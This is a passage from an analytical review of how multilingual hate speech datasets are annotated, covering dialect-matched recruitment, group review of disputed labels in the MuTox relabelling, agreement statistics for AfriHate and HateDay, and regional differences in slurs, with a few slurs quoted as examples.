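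The majority labels of two countries matched on 74% of memes on average. For comparison, Bui and colleagues drew random groups of five from all the countries' labels, as Lee and colleagues had done for English posts, and these groups matched on 79%. The difference is statistically significant but small. The gap was larger for the United States and India, which matched on only 67%. Because the mixed groups contain people from all five countries, they already include some cultural disagreement, and two groups from the same country would probably have matched more often than 79%.

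Local knowledge can produce such a difference, as it did for a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne". The German annotators were the only group in which a majority called it hate speech. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a dispute over Germany's refugee policy. An accurate Hindi translation of the caption doesn't include this background.

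Bui and colleagues also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries had disagreed. The researchers classed about 85% of the explanations as cultural, 10% as ambiguity and 5% as language errors, so careful translation can probably keep language errors to a small share. The cultural share is probably too high, because people asked why Indians and Americans disagreed can usually think of a cultural reason, even if the cause was one undecided annotator. The random groups disagreed on 21% of memes and the two countries on 33%, so a good part of the countries' disagreement was probably ordinary variation between people.

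Such designs are still rare. In their 2026 survey, Dan and colleagues list cross-cultural annotation and shared evaluation methods as unmet needs in multilingual toxicity research. They add that the newer multilingual datasets differ so much in tasks, labels and languages that results are hard to compare.

### One language in several countries

All these comparisons treat each language as one culture. RTP-LX has separate Brazilian and European versions of Portuguese, but its only Spanish version is for Spain, and its documentation doesn't give a country for English. A single label for a whole language can be wrong for many of its speakers. For example, "Paki" is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. The Spanish verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador.

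Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, take these two examples from earlier work. They surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages, then investigated which countries the English, Arabic and Spanish tweets came from, using the location attached to each tweet or, if there was none, the location in the user's profile. Most of the users they could locate were in the United States or Britain for English, Jordan for Arabic, and Chile or Spain for Spanish. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Colombia were among the countries with far fewer users in the datasets than their numbers of speakers would suggest.

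The causes differ by language. For English, the countries' shares match their shares of Twitter users, with a correlation of 0.99. For Spanish and Arabic, the correlations are only 0.43 and 0.21, because some compilers deliberately focused on one country. For example, much of Jordan's share comes from a single large dataset. The estimates are rougher for English than for Arabic, since Tonneau and colleagues could locate the writers of only 8% of the English posts but 52% of the Arabic ones.

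The survey also checked whether annotators came from the same places as the posts. Excluding datasets of synthetic posts, about two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets reported where both the annotators and the posts came from, and the places matched at least partly. None of the 25 English datasets reported both. Most named only a crowdsourcing platform, whose workers could be almost anywhere. For one English dataset from 2018, 48% of the crowdworkers were in Venezuela. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that compilers of English datasets may think of English as American by default, while compilers of Arabic datasets know that a Syrian may not understand a Moroccan post at all.

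A more direct test is to show the same words to speakers of one language in two countries, which removes translation from the comparison. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) did this for stereotypes in Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali. A language model generated pairs of a group and an attribute, such as "Colombians" and "party-goers". Three annotators in each country then said whether each pair was a stereotype. The question is about what people have heard others say, so a "yes" does not mean the annotator agrees with the stereotype or finds it toxic.

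| Country and language | Pairs shown in both countries | At least one said "yes" | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (Spanish) | 1,229 | 65.8% | 31.0% | 11.6% |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 1,229 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 9.6% |
| Portugal (Portuguese) | 1,138 | 79.7% | 45.4% | 21.9% |
| Brazil (Portuguese) | 1,138 | 98.0% | 74.5% | 27.7% |
| India (Bengali) | 650 | 67.5% | 35.6% | 10.3% |
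| Bangladesh (Bengali) | 650 | 97.5% | 87.5% | 44.3% |

By majority vote, more than twice as many items counted as stereotypes in Bangladesh as in India, and far more did in Brazil than in Portugal. Bhutani and colleagues conclude that views of stereotypes differ between countries that share a language. But the gap depends heavily on the rule for combining answers. Mexico is 24 points above Spain if one "yes" is enough, 4 points above by majority vote, and 2 points below if all three annotators must agree.

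Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the shares for each team, is about 0.2 in Spain, Portugal and India, but roughly zero in Mexico (−0.08), Brazil (−0.06) and Bangladesh (0.02). Annotators in the last three countries therefore agreed with their compatriots about as often as they would by chance. The Brazilian figures would fit a team in which one person said "yes" to almost everything, and the Bangladeshi figures a team with two such people. The kappas would also be too low if the researchers had left out pairs that nobody recognised. Either way, the gap between India and Bangladesh may be due more to the six individual annotators than to differences between the countries.

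A difference on a single pair is more informative when there is an independent reason to expect it. All three Mexican annotators recognised the stereotype of Guatemalans as indigenous, and none of the Spanish annotators did. Guatemala borders Mexico, so Mexicans have more chances to hear generalisations about its people. The stereotype of Crimeans as thieves, which all three Portuguese annotators and no Brazilians recognised, has no such obvious explanation. Among more than a thousand pairs, a few splits like that could occur by chance, and only answers from more people in both countries would show whether this one did.

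## Recruiting and training annotators for each language

Many multilingual datasets rely on about three annotators for each language, so the choice of annotators determines much of what the labels can capture. Projects differ in whether they accept fluent non-native speakers, emigrants and people from more than one region. They may recruit crowd workers, students, professionals or members of the groups that hate speech targets. These choices can conflict, because the person who knows the slang best may miss an insult that someone else would recognise.

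### Language, residence and region

Annotators are usually native speakers, but fluent non-native speakers may know things that native speakers don't. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used six people from Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, to label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. All six lived in Germany. Four were native speakers, and two were highly proficient speakers whose first languages were Portuguese and Japanese. Those two may have missed some slang, but people who learned German later in life are often immigrants themselves and may recognise hostile remarks that a native speaker would miss.

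Emigrants may lose track of current slang and politics, and some residents grew up elsewhere, so nationality or residence alone may not show that an annotator knows the local culture. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) built a dataset of YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, labelled for sexism. In their first pilot, they screened annotators only by country of residence. Some recruits' labels differed sharply from the rest. These recruits included one person of another nationality and one national who had been born and lived outside the region. Bazaid and Zubiaga then required annotators' nationality, birthplace and residence to match the dialect's country, and chose three people per dialect after further pilots.

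The stricter rule suits a dataset about how each community judges sexism, but the pilot doesn't show that the people the rule excluded were wrong. Removing people whose labels differ from the group's will raise agreement whether they lack knowledge or hold a minority view. Annotators on the same team could also still apply different standards. All nine annotators got at least 95% of the hidden check items right, but one Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another labelled 55% sexist.

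Matching annotators to a place matters most when the varieties of a language differ widely. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) reports that compilers of Arabic datasets commonly recruit annotators without regard to dialect. It cites a 2022 study in which annotators judged hate speech more leniently in their own dialect. Either annotators unfamiliar with a dialect mistook its harmless slang for abuse, or its own speakers excused too much. Like Abu Farha and Magdy, the paper recommends native speakers of each dialect, but makes an exception for texts close to standard Arabic, which anyone could label. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found that many describe their annotators as native Arabic speakers without naming a dialect.

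Recruiting annotators from several regions is not enough if a majority vote decides the label. The Arabic team for *HateDay*, the dataset with three annotators for each language or country, consisted of an Egyptian, a Tunisian and an Emirati. When a tweet contains Tunisian slang, the Egyptian and the Emirati may not understand it, yet they can outvote the Tunisian. The Spanish team, by contrast, was entirely Mexican, so its members could agree on the label for a Chilean tweet because they had all missed the same insult.

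### Social scientists and members of targeted groups

Some projects also select annotators by training or experience. For *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), researchers hired six native speakers of Rioplatense Spanish, the variety spoken around Buenos Aires and Montevideo, to label comments on news articles. They looked for students or graduates of the social sciences and humanities who often used social media, and avoided people with AI experience, who they thought might bring biases to the task. Applicants took a paid test on ten articles, and nobody failed.

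Four of the six annotators identified as members of targeted groups (women and LGBTI people). They may have experienced hostility towards those groups themselves, but that does not teach them how people insult immigrants or the poor. All six were highly educated. A small team can include members of only a few targeted groups, so a project has to decide which kinds of hate speech it most needs to recognise.

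### AfriHate, from keywords to gold labels

For many languages, crowdsourcing isn't an option. When Muhammad and colleagues built *AfriHate*, they found that platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific lacked annotators for African languages. They recruited and trained native speakers instead, and native speakers also helped to choose the tweets. The process went roughly as follows:

1. Native speakers listed hateful, abusive or controversial keywords. Where these turned up too few hateful tweets, social media influencers asked their followers to add words through an anonymous form, which drew on people from more varied backgrounds. Native speakers then edited the lists. The Swahili list had 36 keywords and the Kinyarwanda list had 626.
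2. The team searched tweets from 2012 to 2023 for these keywords, and also used hashtags, locations and account names. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand, partly from public figures who often posted abuse.
3. Annotators labelled a random sample in each language as a pilot. In Hausa, for example, most tweets were neutral because of ambiguous keywords like "aboki".
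4. In eight languages, the team therefore added a pre-annotation round. Each annotator went through a separate pool of tweets and picked out those that seemed likely to be hateful or abusive.
5. Three or four annotators labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral, and flagged tweets in the wrong language for removal. A language lead, who was also a native speaker, controlled the quality of the work.
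6. The majority vote became the gold label. Where there had been a pre-annotation round, that choice counted as a fourth label beside the three new ones, and three of the four had to match.

This process brought in local words that an outside team would not have thought to search for. Its weak point is the pre-annotation round, where one person decides alone. If that person doesn't know that a harmless-looking word is a slur, the tweet may never reach the colleagues who do. Counting the pre-annotation choice as a vote may also tilt close decisions towards toxicity, because the annotator made that choice while looking for toxic tweets.

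### What raised the agreement scores

Agreement in *AfriHate*, measured by free-marginal kappa, ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that pre-selecting tweets raised some of the scores, through pre-annotation in Hausa and Zulu and hand-picking in Kinyarwanda and Twi. People who pick out tweets that look abusive tend to choose clear cases, which are easy to agree on.

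Their figures fit this explanation, with an average kappa of about 0.73 for the eight languages that had a pre-annotation round and 0.58 for the other seven. But the two groups also differ in team size. In seven of the eight pre-annotated languages, the same three people labelled everything, while the other languages had between 4 and 11 annotators. Three people who work together throughout may develop common habits. Larger teams did not always agree less, though. Amharic's 11 annotators reached 0.63, while Swahili's five reached only 0.55. Pre-selection is therefore the more likely cause, but the data can't rule out team size.

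Pre-selection can also raise free-marginal kappa without making any tweet easier to judge. Of the Twi tweets, 84% ended up as abusive, 11% as hate and 5% as neutral. Suppose that two annotators gave out the three labels at those rates without reading the tweets. Free-marginal kappa assumes that they would agree a third of the time by chance, but they would in fact agree on about 72% of the tweets, so their score would be

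$$\frac{(0.84^2 + 0.11^2 + 0.05^2) - \tfrac{1}{3}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.58$$

The real Twi team scored 0.75, so much of its score could come from the uneven mix of tweets. The same calculation for Kinyarwanda, where about half of the tweets were neutral, gives only about 0.06. The Kinyarwanda team's score of 0.81 is therefore much stronger evidence that the annotators agreed about individual tweets, but Muhammad and colleagues explain both scores in the same way.

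### Language leads

No one person can check labels in 15 languages, so a project needs someone in each language who can tell a careless label from an informed one. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave this role more power. Their dataset covers requests to AI systems rather than social media posts, and annotators judged whether each request was safe. In each of ten African languages, a coordinator oversaw recruitment, reviewed trial tasks, guided three native speakers who lived in the country, and validated their finished work. The coordinator also had a vote on the type of harm.

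A good coordinator can find annotators who aren't listed on any platform and explain the guidelines in local terms. But relying on a coordinator can let one person's views affect every stage. If the coordinator recruits people with a similar background and then validates their labels, the team may agree closely while knowing little about the rest of the country.

When agreement was low, Azime and colleagues told the annotators so and asked them to review their labels, without saying which ones were disputed. This made it harder to copy the majority. After the review, the average Fleiss' kappa for safety was 0.985. The Wolof team agreed completely on nearly 2,000 requests, even when choosing among ten types of harm. The safety question was fairly easy, since a language model had written the requests to be clearly safe or unsafe, but it is hard to believe that three people working independently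 would agree perfectly across ten overlapping categories.

Comparing the team's labels with those from a second source is a better check on both. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural AI-written text sounds in 47 languages, hired three annotators per language through an outside company. In 43 of the languages, it also hired an expert who received close training and labelled items separately. Comparing the two sets of labels exposed serious errors and blind spots that agreement among the three annotators could have hidden.

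### Fact-checkers in four countries

Native speakers found and labelled the tweets for *AfriHate*, but the researchers set the categories. Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues also involved annotators in designing the categories for *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022). Their dataset, XtremeSpeech, contains 20,297 passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. The table compares its design with *AfriHate*, *HateDay* and the 2025 project on English, Urdu and Spanish tweets. The agreement scores use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the teams.

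| Dataset | Annotators | Choice of texts | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriHate | 3 to 11 trained native speakers per language | Keywords and selection by native speakers | Training and pilots in each language | Free-marginal kappa 0.46–0.81 |
| XtremeSpeech | 2 to 4 fact-checkers per country | Found by the annotators | Discussion of example cases | Cohen's kappa 0.23 |
| HateDay | 3 per language or country | Random sample | Common rules and repeated pilots | Unanimous on 93.4% of tweets |
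| English, Urdu and Spanish | 3 postgraduates per language | Keywords | Joint training and regular meetings | Fleiss' kappa 0.82 |

The 13 XtremeSpeech annotators were independent fact-checkers. Anthropologists interviewed them about their knowledge of local communities and extreme speech. The annotators collected passages as they came across them, including in WhatsApp groups that a keyword search would not reach. They labelled each passage as derogatory, exclusionary (calling for or implying the exclusion of a vulnerable group) or dangerous (likely to trigger harm). One Kenyan post says that people had learned that "such horrible things can only be found in Luo Nyanza". Readers have to know that Nyanza is associated with the Luo to see that the post blames an ethnic group.

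Despite their knowledge, the fact-checkers did not agree much. A second fact-checker relabelled 2,500 passages from each country, and kappa was 0.35 in Germany, 0.13 in Kenya, 0.11 in India and 0.08 in Brazil. The Brazilian figure is misleadingly low because nearly all the passages were derogatory, and the annotators agreed on 86% of them. In India, the annotators agreed on only 40%. The task was also harder than most because the dataset had no neutral passages, which are easy to agree on.

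Agreement was lowest on dangerous speech, at 19% across the four countries. The project's definition of dangerous speech requires, among other things, that the speaker has a lot of influence over an audience with grievances to exploit. The person who found the post could know who had written it and where, but the second annotator saw only the text. This missing context may explain part of the disagreement.

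A dispute between the two Kenyan annotators improved the categories. They disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, large ethnic groups then in power, counted as ethnic minorities. One said yes because other groups are often set against them, while the other said no because of their numbers and political power. After discussion, the team added the category "large ethnic group" and relabelled every passage that might be affected. The new category covered 45% of the targets in the Kenyan data. If the categories had been fixed, the annotators would have had to put these passages in ones that didn't fit.

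The title's claim to have listened to "affected communities" is only partly accurate. The annotators were fact-checkers, who see a lot of hostile speech at work but don't necessarily belong to the groups it targets. Both Kenyan annotators were men, for example, although some of the Kenyan passages attacked women. Maronikolakis and colleagues acknowledge that their small set of annotators may have missed some marginalised groups. Because the annotators also chose the passages, any group they overlooked would be missing from the data.

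### One rulebook for every country

*HateDay* avoids that kind of selection by using a random sample of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries. The three annotators in each team trained by labelling 100 posts from older hate speech datasets, and repeated this until their Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.7. Because all annotators followed the same strict rules, readers can compare the 1.7% of Indian tweets labelled hateful with the 0.2% of Kenyan tweets, though Kenyans might set a different threshold for what counts as hateful.

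The pilot can penalise local knowledge, because a team's score drops when one annotator recognises an insult that the other two don't. The score then rises by the same amount whether that annotator teaches the others the insult or gives way. Because the pilot uses posts from older datasets, it also can't test whether a team knows the insults in the new tweets.

The 93.4% unanimity in the final labels is weak evidence that annotators agreed about hateful tweets, because these made up only 0.7% of the total on average. In the Kenyan sample, three annotators could disagree about all 31 hateful tweets and still be unanimous on more than 99% of the sample.

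### Training three languages together

*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* did the most to align its teams, which trained together and met regularly. The nine annotators, all postgraduates in computer science, used the same guidelines in all three languages. In training they discussed insults such as "کتا" (dog), which is derogatory in Urdu, and "hijo de puta" (son of a bitch), which is strong in Spanish. Kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.80 for Urdu and 0.82 for Spanish. Kappa across languages was 0.79 on the 510 tweets that all the teams labelled in English translation.

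Joint training can teach annotators facts about other languages, such as that "dog" is a serious insult in Urdu. It can also lead all the teams to agree on how serious an insult must be before it counts as hateful, and that threshold may come from whichever culture dominates the discussion. For example, Spanish speakers sometimes use "hijo de puta" admiringly among friends, but an annotator who has just helped to define it as a strong insult may become quicker to label such uses as hateful. Using English for the common tweets adds to the risk, since only the English team judged original tweets in its own language.

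The cross-language score of 0.79 is almost as high as the scores within each language. Besides the training, the choice of tweets may help explain this. The team searched for strong swear words and for words like "gracias" and "support", so many tweets were probably easy to label in any culture.

The teams could have measured the effect of the training by labelling the 510 tweets both before and after the joint session. If agreement rose mainly on tweets with references that the session had explained, the annotators had probably gained knowledge. If one team began to label far more tweets as hateful, including tweets it had already understood, it had probably adopted another team's threshold.

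## Group review in each language, step by step

In a 2024 study that appeared at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in 2025, Bell and colleagues relabelled the English and Spanish test clips of MuTox. English and Spanish speakers settled the disputed clips in separate groups, whereas teams that train together across languages can end up sharing one culture's threshold for hate speech.

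### Why MuTox needed new labels

*MuTox* introduced 20,000 labelled clips each for English and Spanish, and 4,000 for each of 28 other languages. The clips last 2 to 8 seconds because annotators struggled to understand shorter ones and had too much to take in with longer ones. To find enough toxic clips in English and Spanish, the team ran the text classifier Detoxify on transcripts, then selected some clips from each type of toxicity it detected and others it rated as clean. Professional annotators with native-level skills then found toxicity in 16% of the English clips and 19% of the Spanish ones.

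The team did not study whether classifiers treat some groups unfairly and left that for later work. Text classifiers often mistake a harmless mention of gay people or Muslims for toxicity because words for these groups appear so often in the abusive comments used as training data. Bell and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier that processes the speech audio makes this mistake less often. They needed to know which clips mention a group, but MuTox had no such labels. They expected many clips to be ambiguous, so they labelled the clips themselves instead of hiring crowd workers.

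### The three stages

There were six annotators, three for each language. Two of the English annotators spoke American English and one spoke British English. The Spanish annotators spoke Cuban, European and Rioplatense Spanish. After a trial on 20 clips, which they discarded, they worked in three stages:

1. Each annotator listened to about 950 clips and answered "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say" to the question of whether the clip contained toxicity. They also noted any mention of gender, sexuality, religion, race or ethnicity, disability or social class. Only then did they open the automatic transcript, which they had to correct for 21% of the clips.
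2. Each annotator went through the majority votes alone and flagged any they disagreed with. Clips on which all three had given different answers went to discussion automatically. Every other clip kept its majority label.
3. The three speakers of each language discussed the flagged clips together. Whoever had flagged a clip explained why, and the group tried to agree on a label. The stated goals were to share cultural knowledge and to establish consensus.

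The process differs from an ordinary vote mainly in its second stage, which lets an outvoted annotator object after seeing the result.

During the first stage, the annotators met often to discuss difficult clips and refine the guidelines, especially those for group mentions, so they were not working fully independently. They agreed, for example, that a description of violence in a news report is not itself toxic. They must have settled some disputes in these meetings before anyone counted the votes. They also drew up a shared list of examples in English and Spanish, so the two languages were probably not separate until the third stage.

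Bell and colleagues say they covered only two languages because the process takes a long time. At their rate of 30 to 45 seconds per clip, each annotator spent about 8 to 12 hours on the first stage. The number of clips matches MuTox's smallest evaluation set, which has only 203 to 250 clips in each of the other languages. Labelling the clips in one of those languages would take an annotator two or three hours, plus the meetings. Finding three Slovak or Swahili speakers who know the guidelines well and can meet regularly may be harder.

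### An invented clip

Suppose that a man in a Spanish clip says "Al lado se mudó un bolita" (a bolita has moved in next door). "Bolita" literally means "little ball", but it is also the name of an illegal lottery in Cuba and a slur for Bolivians in Argentina. The Cuban and European annotators take it as a nickname for a plump neighbour and answer "No". The Rioplatense annotator answers "Yes" and notes that the clip mentions an ethnic group.

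Under a simple majority vote, the clip would go into the dataset as non-toxic and nobody would look at it again. In the second stage, the Rioplatense annotator sees the majority's "No" and flags the clip. At the meeting she explains the word, and the other two can look it up. They change the label to "Yes", for hate speech, and record that the clip mentions Bolivians.

The three annotators could also have given the same clip a label other than "Yes" or "No". Perhaps they all know the slur but notice that the speaker might be a Bolivian joking about himself. If they agree that the clip doesn't show whether he is, they label it "Cannot say". If one of them insists that the word is toxic whoever uses it, and another insists that it depends on the speaker, they label it "No consensus". A longer clip might settle the first case by revealing who is speaking, but it would not settle a disagreement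 about what counts as toxic.

### Flags and final labels

The paper gives percentages for the first four rows of this table and counts for the last two. The other figures follow from the total of 1,954 clips.

| Toxicity labels | Share of clips | Number of clips |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agreed at first | 66% | about 1,290 |
| Two of the three agreed | 32% | about 625 |
| All three differed | 2% | about 39 |
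| Flagged for discussion | 7% | about 137 |
| Final label "Cannot say" | 2% | 40 |
| Final label "No consensus" | 0.4% | 8 |

The flagged clips include the 39 or so on which all three annotators differed. On the other 98 or so, someone contested a majority label, which happened in roughly one in six of the split votes. In the rest, the outvoted annotator did not contest the majority label. They may have noticed their own mistake, lost confidence on seeing that two colleagues disagreed, or decided that the clip was not worth a meeting. Only noticing a mistake clearly improves the labels, and the paper does not report how common each reason was.

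The groups discussed only 98 clips with a majority, so the discussions could have overturned at most about 5% of all labels. The groups usually reached agreement, and only 8 of the 137 flagged clips ended in "No consensus".

The review also left some clips undecided that originally had a definite label. The sizes of MuTox's English and Spanish data sets add up almost exactly to the number of clips that the original annotators labelled toxic or non-toxic, so its makers must have left out the "Cannot say" clips. Yet Bell and colleagues ended up with 48 clips labelled neither "Yes" nor "No". The original annotators may have been more willing to guess what a speaker meant.

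Annotators disagreed on group mentions roughly as often as on toxicity, but discussion resolved the disagreement in all but one of those clips. They agreed more on the transcripts, where about 85% were unanimous and 5% were sent for review, but in seven clips they never agreed on which words the speaker had said.

The paper does not report a kappa, but the free-marginal version follows from the shares above. When two of three annotators agree, one of the three possible pairs matches, so the average agreement between two annotators was

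$$0.66 + \frac{0.32}{3} \approx 0.77$$

With three possible answers, chance agreement is one third, which gives a free-marginal kappa of about 0.65. Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.2 if 18% of the answers were "Yes", as in the original labels, and about 0.4 if 30% were.

Other omissions matter more for judging the review. Bell and colleagues do not say how many labels the discussions changed, how many flags came from each language or which annotators raised them. If the Rioplatense speaker had raised most of the Spanish flags, for example, that would suggest the others were missing regional meanings. Bell and colleagues also do not compare their labels with the original ones.

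### What the groups argued about

The paper prints six of the disputed clips. In most of them, the annotators lacked context that none of them could have supplied. They could not tell whether someone who said "you fuckers" was joking, and they labelled that clip "Cannot say". They also could not tell whether a speaker who said "stop being gay and God will be okay with you" was giving their own view or imitating other people's, but they labelled that clip toxic. According to the text, the group reached no consensus on the clip about a "monster" in the Middle East, but the table of examples lists it as toxic.

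Annotators noticed that Bible readings were common in the data, and two of the Spanish clips sound like examples. In one, the speaker says that if he defeats and kills his opponent, "you will be our servants", which closely matches Goliath's challenge to the Israelites. The table lists this clip as "No consensus". In the other, the speaker demands that the wicked people of Gibeah be handed over to be killed. The annotators recognised the passage but labelled it toxic. Knowing the source did not help much, because the group also needed a rule for whether reading a threat aloud counts as making one.

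A sixth clip contains the n-word. Its label depends on whether the speaker is using the word as a reclaimed slur. The annotators chose "Cannot say" because the guidelines discouraged them from guessing at speakers' identities. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may skew the labels for some dialects. None of the six annotators described themselves as Black, so they had little inside knowledge of the word to share.

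None of these examples shows one annotator teaching the others a local meaning, as one does in the invented clip. The paper reports that many ambiguous clips became clearer in the meetings when the group considered the original audio, but an annotator working alone could also have listened again.

### Speech and text classifiers

Bell and colleagues used the final labels to test four classifiers. They looked especially at the false positive rate, the share of non-toxic clips that a classifier classifies as toxic.

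| Classifier | Learned from | Input during the test | False positives when a clip mentions a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | A word list | Transcript | Increase |
| Detoxify | Text | Transcript | Decrease |
| MuTox, transcript-only version | Text and speech | Transcript | Increase |
| MuTox, full version | Text and speech | Transcript and audio | Decrease |

They conclude that access to speech reduces bias against group mentions. Detoxify avoids this bias without using audio, so the most relevant comparison is between the two versions of MuTox. The full version had fewer false positives, both overall and on clips that mention women, Black people, white people or Muslims.

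However, part of the full version's advantage may come from rarely labelling anything toxic. It had the lowest F1 score of the four. *MuTox* compared the full and transcript-only versions at the same precision, which is the share of "toxic" labels that are correct. On one English test set, the full version found 18% of the toxic clips and the transcript-only version found 58%. At equal precision, a classifier that finds a third as many toxic clips also raises about a third as many false alarms. Rarely labelling clips toxic does not explain why group mentions moved the two versions' rates in opposite directions, so that result is better evidence that hearing the speech helped.

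On the 48 undecided clips, Detoxify and the full version of MuTox had no false positives. This result is harder to interpret because Bell and colleagues had to treat the clips as non-toxic to count false positives, although the annotators had not called them harmless. The sample is also small, especially once divided into clips with and without group mentions. The study includes no significance tests, and Bell and colleagues describe it as exploratory.

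They also ran the text classifiers on the corrected transcripts. Overall scores improved a little, but false positives on clips that mention groups barely changed, so transcription errors were not the main cause of the bias in English and Spanish.

None of this tests the group review. Bell and colleagues could have tested it by scoring the classifiers against both the majority votes from the first stage and the final labels. The overall scores could not have differed much, because the groups discussed only 7% of the clips. The results for undecided clips could have differed more, because the "No consensus" label did not exist before the discussions.

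### Slurs that nobody recognises

In Costa Rica, "nica", a common short form for "Nicaraguan", can be an insult. If none of the three Spanish annotators knew this, they would probably all label a contemptuous Costa Rican remark using the word as harmless. Nobody would flag the clip, and it would count among the 66% on which everyone agreed.

A simple model shows how much the second stage can help. Suppose that a share $p$ of a language's speakers would recognise a slur, and that a project picks three of them at random. The chances that a majority recognises it, and that at least one person does, are

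$$\text{majority: } 3p^2 - 2p^3 \qquad \text{at least one: } 1-(1-p)^3$$

The table also gives the chances for five annotators.

| Share of speakers who know the slur | Majority of three | At least one of three | Majority of five | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 27% | 1% | 41% |
| 20% | 10% | 49% | 6% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 97% |

For a slur that few speakers know, adding annotators makes a majority vote worse, because anyone who knows the word is more likely to be outvoted. With flagging, adding annotators helps, but three annotators would still miss a slur known to 10% of speakers almost three times out of four. Deliberately picking speakers of different varieties, as Bell and colleagues did, should improve the odds for slurs from those varieties, but it won't help with a Costa Rican or Mexican slur unless one of the three knows it. A language lead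 who checks the labels without help adds only one more person's knowledge.

The model assumes that whoever knows the word flags the clip and persuades the others. Only experiments on group discussion can test this assumption. The model also covers only missed slurs. An annotator can mistake a harmless word for a slur and flag it, and the group then has to find out who is right.

### Annotators who were also authors

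All six annotators were core contributors to the paper. This helped because they knew the guidelines thoroughly and had a reason to argue about a two-second clip for as long as necessary, which few crowd workers would do for their usual pay.

But the annotators also knew what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who expects classifiers to wrongly flag harmless group mentions as toxic may be more likely to label a borderline mention harmless. This would raise the false positive counts of all four classifiers, so it would not necessarily favour the one that processes speech. It could still make the bias against group mentions look larger than it is.

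Rank may also have affected the discussions. Two of the six people the paper marks as core contributors are its senior authors. A junior researcher may hesitate to flag a label that a senior colleague supports, or may give way sooner in a meeting. Two of the six had also helped create MuTox, so not everyone was new to the clips.

The annotators lived in France, Britain or the United States and had an average age of 32. They were researchers with similar work, so they may have shared gaps in their knowledge that discussion among themselves would not reveal. Bell and colleagues could have asked outside speakers who did not know the hypothesis to relabel a sample of the clips on which all three annotators had agreed. The review covered those clips only if an annotator had a change of mind.

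### Indonesian speakers from two cities

A discussion can also be used to find the causes of disagreement instead of a final label. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEAHateCheck*, after adapting the English *HateCheck* test sentences to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They translated 655 templates into each language, with minor exceptions. Many templates had a gap for the name of a group, such as "I really can't stand [group] like you". The intended label of each sentence was therefore known in advance.

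Three native speakers of each language judged whether the sentences were hateful, non-hateful or nonsensical. They also flagged any that sounded unnatural or needed more context. A sentence counted as high quality only if all three gave it the intended label and nobody flagged a problem.

After the labelling, Ng and colleagues grouped the sentences by template and by the word that filled the gap. They took the sets with many disagreements or flags to the annotators and tried to sort the problems into wrong annotations, bad grammar and sociocultural differences. Grouping the sentences makes causes easier to find. A disagreement about one sentence may just be a misclick, but if annotators disagree whenever a template names one group of people, and not when it names others, the cause is more likely to involve that group.

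The Indonesian annotators came from Jakarta and Surabaya. Those from Jakarta found the word "dan" (and) too formal for casual hate speech, but those from Surabaya thought it sounded normal. A team from Jakarta alone could have agreed that these sentences were badly translated without learning that the problem was regional. In their discussion, the annotators also found long sentences that followed the English word for word, insults that did not work in Indonesian, and templates, such as those about government, that came across differently depending on which group they named.

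The difference over "dan" concerns how natural a sentence sounds, not whether it is hateful. The Indonesian annotators agreed much less on naturalness (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.13) than on hatefulness (0.90). Ng and colleagues suggest that such low scores reflect differences in how speakers of the same language talk. The score may also be low because few sentences were unnatural.

Their category of sociocultural differences still combines gaps in knowledge, which a discussion can fill, with differences in norms, which it may not settle.

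The unanimity rule also kept many of these differences out of the finished test. If a sentence seemed hateful in one city and harmless in the other, it did not count as high quality, even if the discussion had explained why. The discussion notes preserve some of that information, but developers who look only at a classifier's score will not see it. Both cities are on Java, and the annotators were students or recent graduates in their early twenties, so even the notes cover a narrow part of Indonesia.

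### How few datasets use meetings

Most dataset makers do not hold such discussions, or at least do not report them. Only 8 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' 2025 survey held meetings to resolve disagreements, while 48 took a simple majority. In a separate count, 24 datasets used meetings for quality control, and 10 of these reported using them to refine the guidelines. At most 32 datasets, or about a quarter, held meetings of either kind, since the two counts may overlap.

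The real share could be higher, because quality checks were unreported or unclearly described for about half of the datasets. The survey may also miss recent changes, because Wang and colleagues took most of their datasets from a public catalogue with few entries after 2023. They then added newer ones from the first three pages of results for several searches in early 2025.

They consider meetings a more robust way to resolve disagreements than majority voting, partly because a vote leaves the reasons for a disagreement unexamined. Their survey describes what dataset makers did, but does not test whether meetings produced better labels. Even when a dataset used meetings, its users may not know which countries, dialects or communities the people in the discussion were familiar with, because 78 of the 135 datasets give no demographic information about their annotators.

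## Whether discussion corrects labels or suppresses disagreement

Discussion can spread one annotator's knowledge to the whole team, but it can also spread a mistake or the opinion of whoever argues longest. The final label doesn't show which of these happened. A few experiments and reviews give some idea of how often each does.

### When the persuasive annotator is wrong

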